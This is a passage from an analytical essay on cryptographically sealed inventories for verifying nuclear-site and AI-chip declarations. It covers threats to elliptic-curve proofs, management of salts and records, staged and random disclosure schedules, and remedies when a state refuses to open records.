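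The elliptic curves behind many digital signatures are much more exposed, and quantum computers may not be the only threat to them. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but did not say which methods were affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, based on the methods the NSA told operators to look for. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves.

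No public statement has named a hash function. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the NSA's list covered methods for exchanging keys, signing and certifying, so it would not have included a hash function anyway. The US standards agency NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards, one of which builds signatures entirely from hashes. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that NIST seems to have been referring to a separate result on lattices that Anthropic had published on 30 November, not to the secret discoveries.

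Google's plans are somewhat better evidence. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve. Google is also going ahead with Merkle Tree Certificates, which use hash trees to vouch for websites. It would be strange for Google to do that if it seriously doubted the hashes. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a new attack on SHA-256 or its successor, SHA-3.

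The leaves and roots of a sealed inventory therefore look safe, but some of the tools used with them do not. Groth16 depends on pairings, an operation on elliptic curves, and the NSA's list includes pairing-based cryptography. The prototype's 384-byte proofs are the size that BLS12-381, a popular pairing curve, would produce, and Valsorda counts that curve among those of roughly 256 bits. If somebody broke the curve, an owner could forge a proof that a forbidden move had been legal.

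Such a break would not expose any sealed records, since Groth16 proofs reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. It also would not discredit proofs the inspecting party received and dated before the attack became possible. A proof the owner regenerated afterwards would be worthless, which is the best reason for inspectors to keep the originals. Proof systems that rely only on hashes already exist, but their proofs are often at least a hundred times larger.

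If outsiders could forge a state's signature, they could post a false root in its name, and the state could disown a genuine root by blaming a forger. Handing over the root on paper in front of witnesses would prevent both.

Openings are the part that an eavesdropper could record today and read later. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) explains that the NSA worries about this because it wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. A chip's address will be of little interest by then, but the isotopic composition of a warhead's plutonium may still be sensitive. The parties should send openings over links with post-quantum encryption or carry them by hand.

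### Lost salts and lost records

In the passport system, Perry and Zhukov calculate every salt from one long-term secret key and the record's number, so the owner has very little to store. As with the grid for North Korea, a thief who got the key could test guesses against every sealed record. If the owner lost the key and had no copy of the salts, the whole archive would become unreadable.

Separate random salts limit the damage and need little storage. A new set for a million chips every day takes about 70 gigabytes a year. As a compromise, the owner can use a new key each month and lock the old ones away. The owner can also divide a key among five offices so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

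The records need as much care as the salts. A database upgrade that only reformats 3/12/2026 as 2026-12-03 would make every record unopenable. The owner should store a byte-for-byte copy of the hashed data separately from the working database.

Chips change owners, which warheads rarely do. The seller holds the salts for a chip's early history and may go out of business long before anyone asks about that history. A buyer could insist on receiving the salts with the chip, but could then use them to check guesses about where the seller had used it. The seller could instead leave a sealed copy of the salts with its government, but the government would then hold commercial secrets that the site-by-site tree had kept from it.

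Regular practice openings would reveal losses while they are still easy to repair. An owner that opens a few random records every month will soon notice a corrupted archive and can ask inspectors to check the affected site chip by chip before it seals a new list. If the owner first discovers the loss during a dispute, it will look the same as an owner that is hiding something.

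## Deciding what to open, when, and what happens on refusal

An inspecting party with a complete series of roots still knows almost nothing about the inventory, because it learns only what the owner opens. The two sides therefore have to agree on the order of the openings and on what happens if the owner stops partway.

### Five ways to stage disclosure

The National Research Council committee expected parties to open records by sampling or on an agreed schedule. The table compares five ways to proceed and shows where each would leave the two sides if the process broke down.

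| Disclosure proceeds by | What the inspecting party has learned | What the declaring party has given away |
|---|---|---|
| Detail: totals, then sites, then items | At first, only totals that are hard to check | Little at first, then every address at once |
| Place: one zone at a time | Everything about the opened zones, nothing about the rest | The sites in those zones |
| Random sample | Roughly how many records in the whole list are false | A scattering of sites |
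| Fixed dates | Whatever the calendar has reached | The same, even if relations have soured |
| Concessions: each opening earns something | Whatever it has paid for | Records it can't take back |

When disclosure is staged by level of detail, the first step carries little risk. *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, published in 2014 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, suggests that a state could begin with its total stocks of warheads, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The danger comes when the state discloses its list of sites. If North Korea has 150 sites, that step exposes all of them, whereas opening one of ten equal zones exposes 15.

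The United States would learn more from a random sample of 15 sites than from one zone, though both would reveal the same number of addresses. If 15 of the 150 records were false, the sample would include at least one of them 81% of the time. If North Korea picked the zone itself, the United States would learn nothing from it about the other nine.

Fixed dates save the parties from bargaining over every step, but a date can fall in the middle of a crisis. Trading openings for concessions avoids that problem but favors the United States, which can reimpose sanctions in a day even though North Korea can never make a disclosed address secret again.

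Libya's settlement over the Lockerbie bombing shows how such a trade can stall. In 2003 Libya deposited money with a Swiss bank, worth $4.6 billion in 2024 prices according to *Smart treaties* (Lehmann 2025). The victims' families would get 40% when the UN lifted its sanctions, another 40% when the United States lifted its own, and the rest when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The United States missed the deadline for the last step, and Libya withdrew the remaining money. A state that had disclosed information instead of depositing money could not have taken it back.

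The parties also have to decide who else may see an opening. According to the National Research Council committee, the United States and Russia published the data on nuclear forces they exchanged under the INF and START treaties, while declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention are confidential. The committee thought confidential declarations would bring most of the security benefits. Confidentiality is harder to restore after a leak if the records were sealed, because anyone who has the public root can confirm that a leaked opening is genuine, whereas a government can dismiss an ordinary leaked document as a forgery. An owner can reduce this risk by giving the root only to the other parties.

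### North Korea's freeze, step by step

Philippe and colleagues combine staging by place with staging by concession. Their scenario would run roughly as follows.

1. North Korea stops producing fissile material and weapon components, and puts its existing weapons in monitored storage.
2. It seals a declaration of every site where it makes, stores or deploys nuclear weapons, missiles and their components, with an inventory for each. It hands over the root and agrees not to move anything between sites.
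3. It opens the outer record of one site, which gives the location but not the inventory.
4. Shortly before an inspection, it opens the inner record. Inspectors compare the inventory with what they find, and they can tag the items.
5. The United States makes a concession, and the two sides return to step 3 with another site.
6. After the last site, the United States has the complete declaration and can check it for contradictions and against years of satellite images.

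The United States can challenge a suspicious site at any point. Philippe and colleagues describe the exchange in step 5 as "action for action" and leave the concessions and the pace to the negotiators.

At 18 inspections a year, the limit under New START, inspecting 150 sites would take more than eight years, and the freeze would have to hold the whole time. If talks collapsed after three years, the United States would know about 54 sites and the other 96 would still be sealed.

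The process is probably most fragile near the end. North Korea might open 130 sites and then decide that the weapons at the other 20 were enough to deter an attack. By that point the United States would have made most of its concessions. It could save the largest ones for the final sites, but then North Korea would have to expose most of its force before getting much in return. A seal lets the two sides take smaller steps, but it can't make North Korea more willing to open the final sites.

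### A five-stage schedule for chips

Nobody has published a disclosure schedule for AI chips, so the one below is only an illustration. It assumes two states, each with a million accelerators spread across 64 sites. Satellites can find 40 of each state's sites, and the other 24 are small or military.

| Stage | What each state opens | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First day | Ten records of scrapped chips, as a test, after the two states exchange roots | Both sets of records match their roots |
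| 2. Month 3 | The number of chips of each model | The totals fit outside estimates, or the owner explains the gap |
| 3. Month 6 | The addresses and chip counts of the 40 large sites | Inspectors visit five of them on each side, drawn at random, and resolve every discrepancy |
| 4. Month 12 | The serial number, model and location of 299 chips drawn at random from the large sites | Errors stay below an agreed rate |
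| 5. Month 18 onwards | Six of the 24 remaining sites each year, drawn at random | Both governments agree each year to continue |

The schedule leaves the most sensitive sites until last. If it stopped after stage 3, neither state would have revealed an address that its rival couldn't find from orbit. But a rival could subtract the chips at the 40 large sites from the national total and learn how many were at the small and military ones. A state that objected to this could leave the military chips out of the total in stage 2, but then nobody could compare the total with outside estimates.

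The order also keeps a cheat's false records for the small sites safe for 18 months. If four of the 24 records were false, the first six draws in stage 5 would have a 71% chance of including at least one of them.

Opening all 24 sites would take four years. That is slow, because chips stay in service for about five years and many of those listed on the first day would be gone before inspectors reached them. Sites drawn in later years would therefore need records from the latest root, with older records available for comparison.

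### Who picks the next site

Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides would want sites disclosed in different orders. North Korea may prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. The United States would gain more confidence from sites picked at random.

Suppose again that 15 of the 150 records are false. If the United States draws 30 sites at random, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one false record. If North Korea chooses the 30, it can choose only true ones, reducing that chance to zero. Successful inspections at sites the owner picked show that the procedure works and that the owner told the truth about those sites. However many inspections succeed, they can't be used to estimate how many of the remaining records are true.

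Random selection is also inefficient in the grid tree, which hides the number of sites by giving every point on the map a leaf. With 150 sites among 151,200 points, inspectors would have to open about 20,000 random leaves to reach 20 sites. North Korea could avoid this by sealing a second list with one numbered record per site, each pointing to a grid cell. Inspectors would draw at random from that list, but its length would reveal the number of sites.

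One compromise is to draw records at random within an agreed class. North Korea could seal separate lists for production plants, storage sites and missile bases, and let inspectors draw only from the production plants in the first two years. Their results would be valid for all the production plants. The owner must assign every site to a class when it seals the lists, because otherwise it could move a doubtful record into a class that inspectors weren't due to reach for years. If a class is permanently off limits, as military chips might be, the inspecting party should at least insist on knowing its size.

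Allowing vetoes weakens inspections more than negotiators might expect. If North Korea could strike one site from the random draw of 30, the chance of finding a false record would fall from 97% to 85%. With three vetoes it would fall to 35%, because the draw contains only three false records on average. A right to postpone an inspection weakens inspections less than a right to cancel it, provided the site stays frozen in the meantime.

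### When the owner refuses

Nothing in the mathematics obliges an owner to open a record. There are four main remedies, and each one creates a new risk.

| Remedy | What follows a refusal | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treating refusal as a violation | The owner pays an agreed penalty | An honest owner that has lost its salts pays too |
| Reciprocal openings | The other side stops opening its own records | One refusal can end all disclosure |
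| Keys split among third states | Enough of those states together can open the records | A rival can steal the keys, or put pressure on the states that hold them |
| Timed release | Anyone can read the records after a set time | This happens even if the agreement has collapsed |

**Penalties.** Perry and Zhukov have the parties agree during setup on the penalties for breaking the rules. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls for something similar in a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs. He suggests graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or suspended access to each other's markets.

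The penalty for refusing to open a record has to be at least as severe as the penalty for the worst violation the record could reveal, or a guilty owner will always refuse. British drivers, for example, face similar penalties for failing a breath test and for refusing to take one. But the inspecting party could use a heavy penalty to its advantage by demanding its rival's most sensitive record just to force a choice between exposure and punishment. This is another reason to select records at random.

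The parties could put up money in advance, as Libya did. Some scholars want a program on a blockchain to pay out such deposits automatically, but Lehmann objects that somebody both sides trust would still have to tell the program about any violation. A missing opening is a partial exception, since a program can check on its own whether a record matching the root has arrived by the deadline. But Lehmann also notes that everything in such a contract is public, so the owner would have to publish its inventory to save its deposit.

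**Reciprocity.** If each side opens one record at a time, neither can get far ahead. But if one side refuses, the other's remedy is to refuse too. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, both sides stopped their verification activities, and Patton and Podvig point out that the two countries' continuing pledges to respect the treaty's limits have been difficult to verify since. Equal numbers can also be unfair. If a state with 20 sites and a rival with 200 each open ten, the first reveals half its sites and the second reveals a twentieth.

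**Third states.** The owner could divide a key among five other countries so that any three could rebuild it, as described earlier for five offices of one government. The owner would also have to deposit an encrypted copy of the whole inventory, because the third states would need the records as well as the salts. Depositing ciphertext brings back the fear that led Garwin to replace it with digests in 2001.

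In *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1996) discuss police access to private messages and set out the main objection to escrow schemes. These schemes depend on the key holders following the rules, and a trustworthy government may be replaced by an untrustworthy one that can read everything at once. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) examined the technical risks and costs of giving governments access to keys.

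Splitting the key helps if the holders fail independently. If each of the five had a 10% chance of leaking its share during the agreement, the chance of three or more leaking would be about 0.9%. But three holders in one alliance might give way to the same pressure, and five that ran the same software could lose their shares in one attack. The inspecting party also risks having too few shares available to open anything. If each holder had a 20% chance of losing its share or declining to use it, that risk would be about 6%.

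If the agreement ended, the owner would ask the holders to destroy their shares, and it could never confirm that they had.

**Timed release.** Bellare and Goldwasser propose a "time capsule", encrypted data that takes a set amount of computation to open. The owner splits the capsule among trustees, who can verify their pieces without learning the contents. The computation can start only after enough pieces are combined, so a thief who collected them would still have to do the computation. They designed the capsules so that a government could read a few people's messages but would need too much computation for mass surveillance.

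The expense of opening the capsules would do little to deter a great power, especially in an agreement about AI chips, where the party with the most chips could open them fastest. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a puzzle in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. But the time needed to solve it is still hard to predict. Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that was meant to last about 35 years. A programmer solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years, and another team needed only two months with specialised hardware. A large quantum computer could skip the steps altogether.

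Alternatively, the owner could encrypt its records so that they become readable when a public service issues its random number for a chosen date. Drand, one of the services that Patton and Podvig consider for random draws, supports this. If enough of its operators colluded, they could open the records early. Drand also relies on pairing-based cryptography, one of the methods the NSA has warned about.

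However the delay works, the release goes ahead even if the political situation changes. If North Korea sealed its site list to open in year ten and the talks failed in year three, its enemies would still get the list in year ten. This probably rules out timed release for weapons sites. It is more reasonable for chips, because after six or seven years most of the listed accelerators would be scrap and their old locations would matter much less. A state might accept timed release for old records and penalties for current ones.

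### Sealing before there is a treaty

A state could publish a root years before anyone negotiates an agreement. Glaser and Philippe argue that this would commit it to the current status of its arsenal without making any of that information public. King's College London's *New report argues blockchain could help reduce nuclear risk* describes a proposal to hold national declarations in escrow on a blockchain and reveal them in phases as political conditions change. A newspaper notice would date the root just as well as a blockchain, so the choice of ledger matters little.

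Sealing an inventory early avoids one drawback of ordinary unilateral declarations. The National Research Council committee warned that if the United States published its inventory and Russia did not respond, Washington would lose bargaining leverage. If it shared only a sealed list, it could still bargain with the contents.

The committee also warned that without an agreement, nobody has defined what to declare, and this problem applies to sealed lists too. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia announced informal limits on shorter-range nuclear weapons, without detailed data or checks. Some people later accused Russia of redeploying such weapons, which Russia denied, and there was no agreed way to settle the matter. A sealed list of "warheads" could cause a similar dispute over whether partly assembled weapons count. A list of AI chips would raise the same question about gaming cards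 and broken accelerators. The safest course is to seal more than any treaty is likely to cover, with enough fields in each record for negotiators to apply their own definition later.

Before a treaty, a state could also hedge by sealing two lists, one with its secret sites and one without, publishing both roots without explanation, and later opening whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state sign each periodic commitment together with a hash of the previous one, which ties the state to a single history. The state should also declare publicly what each root covers.

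Even then, other countries would have little reason to feel reassured. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships after 1991, because its military planning and purchasing are open enough for outsiders to check. They are less confident about Russia, which made the same promise but is less transparent. A root from a secretive government would not increase confidence until the government opened part of its declaration.

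Sealing an inventory early helps a state later, when it has to explain its past. Podvig (2018), in *Deferred Verification*, assumes that nuclear-armed states will never let inspectors examine the material in deployed warheads, and argues for declarations that others can verify later. Early seals would suit this approach and would make ministries compile inventories while they still employ people who remember the missing paperwork. NTI expects such records to take time to develop.

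### Distrust, false comfort and honest mistakes

Politicians who have to approve a sealed declaration can't check the cryptography themselves, and their opponents can always describe another way to cheat. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, rather than results from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

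Daley fears a loop in AI agreements, in which worries about spying limit access, limited access leaves doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand more access. A sealed register slows this loop by letting the owner disclose less at a time, but it leaves plenty of doubt because most records stay closed. Daley recommends testing verification methods jointly before the parties' positions become fixed, with independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. For a sealed register, the two sides could build a fictional inventory, plant false records in it and see how many their inspectors find.

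The opposite danger is that a government will overestimate what the root proves. Philippe and colleagues seem too generous when they write that handing it over would fulfil the American demand for a comprehensive declaration. On the first day the United States would have 64 characters and could not tell a full list from an empty one, but a president eager for a success could announce that North Korea had declared everything. The simplest protection is to give no concessions for the root itself and to tie each concession to an inspection.

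Patton and Podvig observe that the same facts can lead to an accusation or a quiet consultation, depending on politics. An error in a sealed record makes an accusation easy, because the accuser can prove that the owner committed to the record. Perry and Zhukov's joint commission could hear such cases in private, but the parties could reduce their number by giving each owner 60 days after the first root to find its own mistakes and seal a corrected list without penalty. The original root would stay in the log, so inspectors could later open the entries for the same serial numbers in both versions and check whether the changes looked like corrected typing errors or missing chips.
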